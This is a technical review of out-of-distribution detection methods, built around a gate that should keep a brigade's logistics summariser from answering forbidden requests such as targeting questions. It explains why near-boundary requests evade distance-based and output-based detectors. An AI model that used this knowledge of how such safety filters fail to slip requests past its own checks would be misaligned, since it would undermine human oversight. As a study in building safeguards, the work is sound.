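Researchers use similar names for opposite error rates. Liu and colleagues' "FAR@95" is the share of out-of-distribution texts that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. Arora, Huang and He use "FAR95" for the share of in-distribution texts that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of out-of-distribution ones. For the brigade, that would be the rate of false refusals.

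Arora, Huang and He's rate also depends on a threshold that the tester sets using the out-of-distribution examples, so the threshold changes with each test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this because a deployed system needs one threshold, chosen before anyone knows which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. The miss rate at 95% acceptance avoids the problem because its threshold depends only on permitted requests.

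They also argue that neither AUROC nor a single error rate shows how sensitive a detector is to small changes in the threshold. Their alternative scales the scores from 0 to 1 and averages both error rates over all thresholds, so lower is better. On one test set, ODIN had a higher AUROC than a rival detector (0.991 against 0.974) but did worse on the new measure (0.336 against 0.264). The result depends on how the designer scales the scores, and Mahalanobis distance has no natural maximum, so the measure is hard to apply to the brigade's gate. A plot of both error rates against the threshold would show the same sensitivity without scaling.

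### Are the results on distant text too good?

When a test pairs two whole datasets, a detector may succeed by relying on differences in length, punctuation, source or layout as well as subject. Liu and colleagues do not report matching their distant texts for length, and newsgroup posts are usually much longer than the questions and captions they used as unfamiliar text. The likelihood test by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used the same newsgroup posts and had the same weakness. The banking and travel tests are less affected because all their requests are short sentences from the same collection.

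Arora, Huang and He criticised the field in 2021 for testing on arbitrary pairs of datasets. They argued that people rarely submit input meant for a different task, because they usually know what a system is for. If so, staff officers would seldom ask a logistics summariser for a recipe, and their out-of-scope requests would more often concern logistics. The gate still has to handle unrelated requests, but success on them may be weak evidence that it will catch the mistakes people actually make.

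Their distinction between background and semantic shift has a simple mathematical form. They divide an input's features into semantic ones, *s*, which depend on the class, and background ones, *b*, which do not, and assume that the two are independent. The probability of the input is then

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*s*) *p*(*b*)

while the probability of a class *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*y*)

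The background appears in the first expression and cancels out of the second. A detector that estimates how probable the text is will therefore react to a new format even if the meaning stays the same, but an ideal classifier's confidence will not. Arora, Huang and He acknowledge that real text does not divide neatly into background and meaning, but they produced the effect deliberately by adding encyclopedia passages to one set of film-review sentences and online comments to another. The more unrelated text they added, the better perplexity separated the two sets, although both consisted of film reviews.

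They also trained a simple word-count classifier on 80% of the mixed texts from both datasets and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was at least 0.967 on all 12 of their background shifts, but only 0.720 when the unfamiliar texts were news stories from other categories of the same collection. Word counts can still work well within one collection, since the classifier reached 0.996 on encyclopedia articles about different kinds of subject. Because word counts were enough to separate every pair of datasets that differed mainly in background, a high AUROC on such a pair does not show that a detector has recognised the task.

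The hardest of these tests used film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. Perplexity separated the edited reviews from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.535, and the RoBERTa classifier's top probability did so with 0.637. Even the word counter trained on both kinds reached only 0.775. An edited review is still a film review, so a sentiment classifier should arguably accept it. But a mission-scope gate may have to reject a request that differs only slightly from a permitted one.

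The brigade can check whether its gate responds to the task or just the format by changing one at a time. Someone could paste in several pages of a cooking manual and ask for a summary, which keeps the length and instruction of a permitted request but changes the subject. The summary in the ally's format keeps the subject but changes the format. If the gate passes the first and blocks the second, its near-perfect score on one-line recipe requests mostly reflected differences in format.

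#### The out-of-scope requests in CLINC150

CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests are closer to the permitted ones than requests from a separate dataset would be, but they may still be distant from any single task. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of these requests by hand and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. The collection is therefore mainly a test of distant requests for a model with one job, though it may contain many near-boundary requests for an assistant that covers 150 intents.

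To test requests nearer the boundary, they withheld 5 of the 15 banking intents, choosing ones that resembled the remaining 10. They trained RoBERTa on five examples of each permitted intent and flagged a request when the model's highest intent probability was low. This caught 97.0% of CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests and 78.4% of the withheld banking requests. The model assigned 83.8% of permitted requests to the correct intent in both cases, so the two detection rates can be compared fairly.

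The gap looks smaller on credit-card requests, with 96.7% of distant requests detected and 86.8% of near-boundary ones. But Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test, using examples of the forbidden requests. The stricter threshold for the near-boundary test reduced accuracy on permitted requests from 81.2% to 64.5%. A deployed gate can't change its threshold to suit the kind of forbidden request it is about to receive.

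Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on half of the banking intents, and Mahalanobis distance detected the other half with an AUROC of 0.821. Podolskiy and colleagues measured 0.984 with RoBERTa on CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests. Part of this difference may come from training, since Podolskiy and colleagues trained their model on all 150 intents, but the gap is another reason not to treat 0.984 as a measure of performance near a boundary.

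### Tests on newer models

Two arXiv searches found no study that repeats the LLaMA comparison on a large open-weight model from 2025 or 2026. Such a study may exist, but until one is found, it is unclear whether newer models have closed the gap. A 2024 follow-up, *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, covers the same banking and travel domains but still uses LLaMA-7B.

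The closest recent evidence comes from Saghir, who tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B without fine-tuning it. He averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens and measured the cosine distance from this average to the ten nearest permitted examples. He matched the permitted and unfamiliar texts by word count.

| Dataset | Permitted text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | Supported assistant requests | Unsupported requests | 0.921 |
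| AG News | World news | Sports news | 0.904 |
| SNIPS | Five assistant intents | Two other intents | 0.806 |
| CLINC150 | Supported assistant requests | Its own out-of-scope requests | 0.668 |
| News categories | The five most common | All other categories | 0.638 |
| Banking77 | 50 banking intents | 27 other banking intents | 0.573 |

The banking result is only a little better than guessing and far below the 0.896 for frozen LLaMA-7B. Qwen3-0.6B has less than a tenth as many parameters as LLaMA-7B, and Banking77 divides one subject into much finer intents than CLINC150 does, so the gap does not show that newer models are worse at the task. The difference between easy and hard tests does persist in a newer model after matching for length, and a very small model may be almost unable to detect near-boundary requests without further training.

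Newer benchmarks have begun to grade unfamiliar text by its distance from the task. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which describes a software library for building text classifiers, uses four grades of equal size: other classes from the same category, classes from other categories in the same dataset, text from a different dataset, and gibberish. If a tester pooled the four grades, a detector that missed all of the closest requests but caught everything else would still score 75%.

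The brigade could use a similar scale. The closest grade would be targeting questions about the same reports, followed by questions about other staff work, then questions about recipes, and finally strings of random characters. The brigade should calculate a separate miss rate for each grade, using the single threshold it intends to deploy.

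## Why do near-boundary requests look in-scope to a detector?

The convoy question could pass the brigade's gate for any of four reasons. Its embedding may mostly reflect its subject, which it shares with permitted requests. The embedding may reflect the request for a target, but too weakly to stand out from ordinary variation. Some permitted requests may have almost the same embedding as forbidden ones. The rule may depend on facts that are not in the text, such as who is asking. A designer needs to know which reason applies, because a better formula can recover a weak signal but cannot supply missing facts.

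### Subject and style can outweigh the action

"List the fuel convoys that arrived late" and "list the fuel convoys that we should strike" share a subject, a form and most of their words. The difference that matters to the brigade is in the last few words, and averaging over all tokens can dilute it. The assistant that confused reading a text message with sending one made a similar error.

*Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector meant to give the action more weight. Semantic role labelling automatically identifies who did what to whom. In "our guns struck the convoy", it marks "our guns" as the agent, "struck" as the verb and "the convoy" as the thing acted on. The detector averages the token vectors in each part and joins the three averages to the embedding of the whole sentence. In a 15-token sentence, a one-token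 verb contributes a fifteenth of a plain average but makes up a quarter of this detector's final vector.

The table compares this detector with an earlier one built on the same RoBERTa model. It shows miss rates at 95% acceptance, averaged over four permitted tasks.

| Score | Earlier detector | Detector with semantic roles |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 33.7% | 24.7% |
| Energy | 31.0% | 20.7% |
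| Cosine distance | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The output scores improved a lot, while the distance scores had little room to improve. The miss rate for Mahalanobis distance fell from 6.0% to 0.8% on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.6% to 2.2% on film-review sentences.

The role labels do not account for all of the gain. Zou and colleagues also added transformer layers and an extra training task, in which the model identifies the role of a partly hidden phrase. When they tested the parts separately on long film reviews, the version with role labels but no extra task cut the miss rate for top probability from 46.3% to 25.4%. Adding the extra task cut it further, to 18.3%. On a set of short questions, the version without the extra task did slightly worse than the earlier detector. They also write that they chose settings by performance on the test sets, although elsewhere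 they mention development sets. Using the test sets this way would make the results look better than they would on new data.

A more basic problem is that all these tests paired different datasets, such as film reviews with general questions, so the action was never the only difference. The closest evidence is a few selected sentences about films from other datasets, which the new detector caught and the earlier one mostly missed. The film reviews that people edited to reverse their sentiment support this explanation better, because both perplexity and top probability did poorly on them.

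Even perfect role labels might not be enough for the brigade. "List the convoys that the enemy struck" is a request for a permitted summary, while "list the convoys that we should strike" is a request for targets. Both have the same verb and object, but they differ in the agent and in the word "should", which is outside the three labelled roles.

An embedding can also lack the relevant information altogether. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training did not reward the classifier for separating dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

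The brigade's language model probably does better than this. It can give different answers to the two convoy requests, so its activations must differ somewhere, but the difference may still be too small for a distance score to detect.

### Small differences get lost among irrelevant directions

An idealised calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each embedding has 768 numbers, as in the smaller standard version of the BERT text encoder. Suppose also that permitted requests follow a normal distribution whose mean and covariance the designer knows exactly. Mahalanobis distance then amounts to measuring each request in 768 independent directions, in standard deviations, and adding up the squares:

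*D*² = *z*<sub>1</sub>² + *z*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *z*<sub>768</sub>²

For permitted requests, each of the 768 terms in the squared distance has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The squared distance therefore has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. A threshold of about 834 accepts 95% of permitted requests.

Now suppose that targeting questions differ from permitted requests by 3 standard deviations in one direction and are otherwise the same. Only about one in 740 permitted requests lies that far out on the same side, so the shift is large along that direction. But it adds only 3² = 9 to the average squared distance, which rises from 768 to 777. The gate flags about 8% of the targeting questions, compared with 5% of permitted requests, and the AUROC is about 0.56.

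If a request shifts by 3 standard deviations in 100 directions, it adds 900 instead of the 9 it would add in one direction, and the gate almost always catches it. A recipe request probably shifts in many directions, because it differs in vocabulary, subject, length and format.

The next table keeps the single shift of 3 standard deviations and varies the number of directions that the distance includes.

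| Directions included | Threshold on *D*² at 95% acceptance | Targeting questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 85% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 49% |
| 100 | 124 | 16% |
| 768 | 834 | 8% |
| 4,096 | 4,246 | 6% |

The last row matches the size of an activation in Llama-3 8B. With 768 directions, the single shift would have to be about 8 standard deviations for the gate to catch half of the targeting questions, and about 12 to catch 95%.

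With a threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, a probe that measures only the relevant direction also accepts 95% of permitted requests, and it catches about 91% of the targeting questions. The squared distance in the table's first row catches 85% because it also flags shifts in the opposite direction, so it needs a higher threshold to accept the same share of permitted requests.

The probe has an advantage only along that direction. If another kind of forbidden request shifts by 3 standard deviations at right angles to it, the probe flags only 5% of those requests, the same rate as for permitted ones. If the shift is 60 degrees from the probe's direction, half of it lies along that direction, and the probe catches about 44%.

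Real embeddings do not meet these assumptions exactly, so the percentages are not predictions. Real shifts can also be much larger than 3 standard deviations. When fine-tuning gathers permitted requests into tight clusters, their standard deviation falls, so the same absolute shift spans more standard deviations.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant directions in four image models. They compared ordinary Mahalanobis distance with a version that kept only the 32 to 256 most useful directions, chosen using unfamiliar images. The reduced version raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing directions to detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection of other sets worse. A designer who has only examples of permitted requests cannot choose directions this way.

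### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A different remedy is to cancel the irrelevant directions without identifying them. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, did this by subtracting a second distance. Their method takes the squared distance to each class, *D<sub>c</sub>*², which uses the shared covariance *S*, and subtracts the marginal distance *D*<sub>0</sub>², which uses the overall mean *μ* and covariance *S*<sub>0</sub>:

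RMD(*h*) = min<sub>*c*</sub> [*D<sub>c</sub>*²(*h*) − *D*<sub>0</sub>²(*h*)]

The formula comes from a ratio of probabilities. Under a normal distribution, the log of the probability density for class *c* is

log *p<sub>c</sub>*(*h*) = −½ *D<sub>c</sub>*²(*h*) − ½ log det *S* + constant

The density for all permitted requests together, *p*<sub>0</sub>, has the same form with *D*<sub>0</sub>² and *S*<sub>0</sub>. Subtracting one from the other and doubling gives

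2 [log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*h*) − log *p<sub>c</sub>*(*h*)] = *D<sub>c</sub>*²(*h*) − *D*<sub>0</sub>²(*h*) + log det *S* − log det *S*<sub>0</sub>

The last two terms are the same for every request, so they do not affect the ranking. The score is high when a request fits the general background better than it fits any single class. The same reasoning applies, at the token level, to the ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base.

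#### Why the subtraction can work

Ren, Fort and colleagues illustrated the method with simulated data of 1,024 numbers per example. The two permitted classes differed only in the first number, which averaged −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the out-of-distribution examples, the first number averaged −3 or 3. The other 1,023 numbers had the same distribution in every example.

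An out-of-distribution example at 3 is 2 units from the nearest class mean, or 8 standard deviations, which adds 64 to its squared distance. The squared distances of permitted examples vary by about 45 around their average, so the two groups overlap. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.831.

Without class labels, the first number has a variance of 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625. The example at 3 has a squared distance of 9/1.0625, or about 8.5, from this background, so the subtraction leaves about 55.5 of the original 64. For permitted examples, the first number contributes about 1 to each distance on average, so little remains. The other 1,023 numbers have nearly the same mean and variance with or without class labels, so their contributions cancel, and the relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

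#### Results on real data

The table shows results from Ren, Fort and colleagues. In the DNA test, the out-of-distribution examples came from bacteria missing from the ten training classes. In the photograph test, the permitted images showed 100 kinds of object and the out-of-distribution images showed ten other kinds.

| Test | Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
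| CLINC150 requests | BERT, not fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC150 requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| DNA sequences | BERT-style, not fine-tuned | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| DNA sequences | BERT-style, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |
| Photographs | Image network trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |

On CLINC150, the subtraction gave a large gain before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features. The gain persisted on DNA, where the ordinary distance was also unstable. As one network trained for longer and became more accurate, its Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531, while the relative version's AUROC rose and then levelled off.

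Li and colleagues later found that relative Mahalanobis distance did little or nothing to improve detection with image transformers and sometimes made it worse, although it helped an older type of network.

Which directions are useful also varies. In the photograph test, unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but in the fine-tuned RoBERTa model tested on CLINC150, out-of-scope requests stood out in the directions with little variance. A rule that always kept only the high-variance directions, or only the low-variance ones, would fail in some models.

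#### What the brigade would need

Ren, Fort and colleagues fit the background to the same permitted examples with the labels removed, so their method needs no separate background dataset. It does need at least two classes, because if all the brigade's requests form one class, *D<sub>c</sub>*² and *D*<sub>0</sub>² are identical and every request scores zero.

The brigade could label its requests as "fuel" or "ammunition", but this might remove the signal it needs. The subtraction keeps directions that separate fuel from ammunition and cancels directions in which both groups have the same mean and spread. If the targeting direction is one of those cancelled, the convoy question's shift adds 9 to both distances and disappears from the difference. The method works only if forbidden requests differ from permitted ones in roughly the ways that permitted classes differ from one another. This condition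 is more plausible with CLINC150's 150 intents than with two kinds of supply.

Alternatively, the designer could fit *μ* and *S*<sub>0</sub> to a separate background dataset. Suppose the background has the same mean as the permitted requests in some direction, but *v* times their variance. A request that is *z* standard deviations from the permitted mean then contributes

*z*² − *z*²/*v* = *z*² (1 − 1/*v*)

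to the relative distance. If *v* = 1, the contribution is zero. If *v* = 9, a shift of 3 contributes 8, so the subtraction preserves most of the signal.

A useful background would therefore vary widely in what users ask for, but match the permitted requests in length, format and vocabulary. Other staff work on the same logistics reports would be a better background than general web text, which varies more than the brigade's narrow task in almost every direction, so little would cancel. Even if a good background cancelled all but 100 of 768 directions, the earlier table suggests that the gate would catch only about 16% of requests that shift by 3 standard deviations in a single direction.

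### When permitted and forbidden requests overlap

In the same calculation, the probe that measured only the relevant direction still missed 9% of the targeting questions. Some of these questions lie closer to the permitted mean than some permitted requests do, so every threshold makes errors. A threshold halfway between the two means would miss 6.7% of targeting questions and refuse the same share of permitted requests. Under the calculation's assumptions, no other score computed from the same embedding could beat the probe at the same false-refusal rate. The full Mahalanobis distance missed 92%. Overlap accounts for 9 of those percentage points and irrelevant directions for the other 83.

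Li and colleagues similarly divided the errors of real image models. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and treated its remaining error on held-out images as overlap. On a difficult near-boundary test, the error (1 − AUROC) was above 5% even for their largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. A non-linear classifier might separate some of the images that the linear one could not, and another layer might contain more information, so their claim that this error is irreducible for any method that uses the features is too strong.

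The brigade could run the same test by training a probe on matched pairs of permitted and forbidden requests. If the probe separates new pairs well but Mahalanobis distance does not, irrelevant directions are probably the problem. If both fail, the embeddings may overlap, or the probe may have had too few examples.

#### What learnability theory proves

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when an algorithm that trains only on permitted examples can approach the best possible detector. Their work extends a conference paper from 2022. For a gate with one permitted class, they measure a rule *g* by its risk:

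*R<sub>α</sub>*(*g*) = (1 − *α*) *R*<sub>in</sub>(*g*) + *α* *R*<sub>out</sub>(*g*)

With the simplest measure of error, *R*<sub>in</sub> is the false-refusal rate, *R*<sub>out</sub> is the miss rate, and *α* is the share of requests that are forbidden. Let *g<sub>n</sub>* be the rule that an algorithm produces from *n* permitted examples. Detection is learnable for a family of situations if some algorithm satisfies

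E[*R<sub>α</sub>*(*g<sub>n</sub>*)] − inf<sub>*g*</sub> *R<sub>α</sub>*(*g*) ≤ *ε*(*n*)

in every one of them, where E is the average over possible training sets and *ε*(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

A detector trained only on permitted requests can't learn which rule is best when permitted and forbidden requests overlap and the share of forbidden requests, *α*, is unknown. Suppose that 10% of permitted requests and 10% of forbidden ones have embeddings in a shared set, with the same distribution within it, and that all other requests are easy to separate. If 1% of requests are forbidden, the best rule accepts the shared set, which causes errors on 0.1% of all requests, while rejecting it would cause errors on 9.9%. If 99% are forbidden, the best rule rejects the shared set. The training examples have the same distribution in both cases, so adding more of them doesn't help.

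Fang and colleagues proved that any such overlap makes detection unlearnable for a wide class of neural-network detectors with one permitted class, including those that use top probability or energy. They also proved impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on *α*. Those results arise because a ranking that works best for one kind of forbidden request may not work best for another.

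A gate can still be useful when the problem is "unlearnable". In the example, a gate that accepts the shared set still catches 90% of forbidden requests. Permitted examples alone cannot settle whether to accept that set, but the brigade can settle it by deciding how many false refusals it will tolerate.

Detection can be unlearnable even when permitted and forbidden inputs never overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved this even under a weaker standard of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary between situations without a common limit. Any finite set of permitted examples leaves gaps, and the algorithm cannot determine whether a gap contains permitted requests it has not yet received or forbidden ones.

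A guaranteed margin solves this problem. Suppose every forbidden request lies more than a known distance *τ* from every permitted one. The gate can then accept a request if it lies within *τ* of a stored permitted example and reject it otherwise. This rule, a simple nearest-neighbour detector, never accepts a forbidden request, and its false-refusal rate approaches zero as the store grows. Fang and colleagues similarly found that, with such a margin and some further conditions, *k*-nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result.

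Garov and Chaudhuri showed that a common limit on the number of examples exists if the permitted region also has a limited size. That limit may still be impractically large. A square with sides of 10*τ* divides into 100 squares with sides of *τ*, but a 768-dimensional cube of the same width divides into 10<sup>768</sup> smaller cubes. Real embeddings occupy only a small part of such a space, so a gate may need far fewer examples, but the brigade cannot work out how many from the theorem alone.

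Recipe requests plausibly have such a margin, but the convoy question may not. Fang and colleagues note that some near-boundary tasks may involve overlap, but their theorems do not show that every near-boundary task is impossible, and they leave open whether near-boundary detection is feasible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. If so, a good score on a benchmark with a wide margin gives the brigade little reason to expect a good score where the margin is narrow.

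#### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods would still be flawed even if researchers improved their formulas. A distance score measures whether an embedding is unusual, and an output score measures whether the model is uncertain about its answer. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

Output scores can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar and familiar inputs look unfamiliar. A small classifier trained only on cars and trucks confidently labelled many dogs as trucks. Classifiers were also often uncertain about familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct. Output scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

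A more accurate model of the permitted data does not necessarily improve detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, permitted inputs are single numbers centred on 0 and out-of-distribution inputs are centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the permitted inputs scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A very inaccurate model centred far to the left scores larger numbers as more unusual, which is the best possible ranking in this example and gives an AUROC of about 0.92. But the designer would need to know where the out-of-distribution inputs lie to choose that model.

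Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which requires some assumption about that distribution. They acknowledge that adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the inputs that arrive later, and that this is often unrealistic. The brigade would therefore still have difficulty anticipating forbidden requests.

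The argument may also not apply broadly. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and only one experiment used a language model. The brigade's model has learned from much more varied text than its summaries, and Li and colleagues agree that broad pre-training usually helps detection.

The margin result from Garov and Chaudhuri supports a further reply, although they published it earlier, in response to the impossibility theorems. If every forbidden request is far from every permitted one, asking whether a request is far from the permitted ones gives the same answer as asking whether it is forbidden. The "wrong question" is then harmless, but it becomes a problem near the boundary, where the two answers can differ.

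### When the text does not settle the matter

Suppose the brigade lets its logistics staff, but not visiting contractors, request ammunition summaries. The gate receives 1,000 requests with identical wording and attachments, 970 from staff and 30 from contractors. A gate that reads only the text gives all of them the same score, so it must either pass the 30 forbidden requests or block the 970 permitted ones. Its AUROC on these requests is 0.5, whatever layer, distance or training data the designer chooses.

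If the gate also received the sender's role, an ordinary access rule could decide these cases without a statistical score.

Missing context is sometimes easier to recover because it appears earlier in the conversation. "Put them in order of priority" is a reasonable follow-up to a list of late deliveries, but after a list of enemy convoys it may be a request for targets. A gate that scores the whole conversation has the information needed to distinguish the two.

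Even when everything relevant is in the text, the rules determine which differences matter. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breed frequencies would assign every dog a much lower probability than any cat. That difference is irrelevant if the goal is to detect animals other than dogs and cats. Li and colleagues conclude that "the definition of OOD is ultimately user-defined". Similarly, the ally's format looks unusual, but the rules permit it.

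The argument about missing authority rests on logic rather than experiments. Labels in benchmarks such as CLINC150 are based only on each request's text, so they cannot show how often authority or context would change the label. The brigade could estimate this by having reviewers label a sample of real requests twice, first from the text alone and then with the sender's role, the earlier conversation and the current orders. If the second label differed for 4% of requests, a text-only gate that matched the first labels perfectly would still be wrong on those requests.

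## Can fine-tuning make the boundary easier to detect?

Fine-tuning on the permitted task often makes near-boundary requests easier to detect, but it can make text from an unfamiliar source harder to detect. Published conclusions can therefore look contradictory. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from LLaMA tests by Liu, Zhan and colleagues that fine-tuning can improve detection, while *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it can worsen detection.

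### Frozen and fine-tuned models miss different text

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compares pretrained RoBERTa with the same model fine-tuned as a classifier. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, then the miss rate at 95% acceptance.

| Permitted text | Unfamiliar text | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from tests of logical inference | 1.000; 0% | 0.945; 28.5% |
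| Long film reviews | Short film-review sentences | 0.996; 0.4% | 0.893; 61.8% |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | 0.550; 93.9% | 0.877; 46.7% |

The frozen model detected unfamiliar text nearly perfectly when it came from another dataset, but performed close to chance when it came from the same news collection. Fine-tuning halved the miss rate on the news test, but almost half of the unfamiliar stories still went undetected.

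Chen and colleagues found the same reversal with eight pairs of permitted and unfamiliar text. In four pairs, the texts came from different sources but had the same classes, such as tweets and Wikipedia comments that a model sorts into toxic and harmless. Fine-tuning raised the average miss rate on these pairs from 29.9% to 81.0%. In the other four, the unfamiliar text belonged to classes missing from training, and fine-tuning cut the average miss rate from 70.7% to 33.9%.

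### What training adds and what it discards

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places text from one source in a single tight group. In Uppaal and colleagues' news collection, the centres of two categories were only 3 degrees apart on average. Text from another source forms a separate group, so a distance detector finds it easily, but news from a held-out category falls inside the permitted group.

After one pass through the training data, the average angle between category centres was 89 degrees. News from held-out categories overlapped less with the permitted clusters, but text from other sources became harder to detect because the model placed such text between the permitted clusters it most resembled.

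Fine-tuning also removes information that the task does not need. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of short film-review sentences and regularly tested its embeddings with two probes. One predicted the length of a text, and the other whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As training continued, both probes became less accurate, and Mahalanobis distance became worse at flagging long film reviews. The long reviews average 230 tokens and the short sentences 19, so length alone would separate most of them, but a model does not need length to judge sentiment.

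These trends are only a correlation, but another experiment supports the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained the output layer first and then the rest of the model, which preserves more of the original features. With this method, the miss rate on text from new sources fell from 81.0% to 60.3%, but the miss rate on unseen classes rose from 33.9% to 41.6%.

Chen and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector accepts text from a new source, because models often make more mistakes on such text. The brigade might prefer a detector that ignores the source, since its rules permit summaries in the ally's format. But that detector would lose some of the cues that make a one-line recipe request easy to catch.

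The brigade also can't assume it will see the same improvement near the boundary, because these studies trained classifiers with labelled categories, while its own model is being trained to write summaries.

The length of training matters too. In one of Uppaal and colleagues' tests on distant text, the AUROC fell from 95.5 out of 100 after one pass through the data to 91.9 after ten. On the news test, a single pass separated much of the overlapping text. The brigade's designer could save the model at several points in training and test the gate on each version.

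### Using both models

Chen and colleagues also combined the frozen and fine-tuned models in a score they call GNOME. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance in each model, rescales both distances using permitted examples, and averages them:

*G* = ½ [(*D*²<sub>frozen</sub> − *m*<sub>frozen</sub>) / *s*<sub>frozen</sub> + (*D*²<sub>tuned</sub> − *m*<sub>tuned</sub>) / *s*<sub>tuned</sub>]

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of each squared distance among permitted examples. Without this step, the model with the larger distances would dominate the average. The table shows average miss rates at 95% acceptance. In the last column, the unfamiliar text came from different tasks altogether.

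| Embeddings | Same classes, new source | Unseen classes | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% | 32.3% |
| Both (GNOME) | 36.9% | 36.1% | 13.0% |

The combined score is the best all-round choice, but its averages hide large differences between datasets. In the tests with unseen classes, it missed 1.5% of unsupported assistant requests in ROSTD but more than 60% of the unfamiliar stories in each of two news collections.

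Equal weights may also be wrong for the brigade. Suppose that three of its requests have these rescaled distances:

| Request | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Summary in the ally's format | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Convoy question | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

With equal weights, any threshold that passes the allied summary also passes the convoy question. Giving the fine-tuned model more weight allows a threshold of 1.5 to classify all three inputs correctly. Chen and colleagues kept the weights equal because tuning them requires examples of unfamiliar text, but they note that a user who knows what kind of unfamiliar text to expect could tune them.

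The GNOME score needs a second pass through the original model, but it missed fewer cases than a combination of fine-tuned models. Across the eight pairs, GNOME missed 36.5%, while averaging the distances from five fine-tuned copies missed 55.4%.

### Contrastive training

A designer can also change the training itself. Contrastive training adds a loss that pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The hope is that unfamiliar text will then fall in the gaps. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, proposed a version with a margin. For a batch of *M* examples with embeddings of *d* numbers, it uses

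*L*<sub>same</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1/|*P<sub>i</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*p* in *P<sub>i</sub>*</sub> ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>p</sub>*‖²

*L*<sub>different</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1/|*N<sub>i</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*n* in *N<sub>i</sub>*</sub> max(0, *ξ* − ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>n</sub>*‖²)

*L*<sub>margin</sub> = (*L*<sub>same</sub> + *L*<sub>different</sub>) / (*dM*)

*P<sub>i</sub>* contains the other examples in the same class as example *i*, and *N<sub>i</sub>* contains the examples from other classes. The margin *ξ* is the largest squared distance between any two examples of the same class in the batch. The model trains on its usual classification loss plus a multiple of *L*<sub>margin</sub>.

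Suppose each embedding is a single number, with two fuel requests at 0 and 2 and two ammunition requests at 3 and 4. The largest squared distance within a class is 2² = 4, so the margin *ξ* is 4. The only mixed pair with a squared distance below the margin is 2 and 3, at 1. Training pushes these two apart while it draws each class together.

With RoBERTa-large, this loss cut the average miss rate for Mahalanobis distance on text from other tasks from 7.3% to 1.7%, and accuracy on the permitted tasks hardly changed. It helped much less near the boundary. When Zhou and colleagues held out one class of a dataset as unfamiliar, the miss rate fell only from 74.1% to 72.7% on newsgroup posts and rose from 56.1% to 61.3% on questions classified by answer type. No method they tried on these held-out classes reached an AUROC of 0.8.

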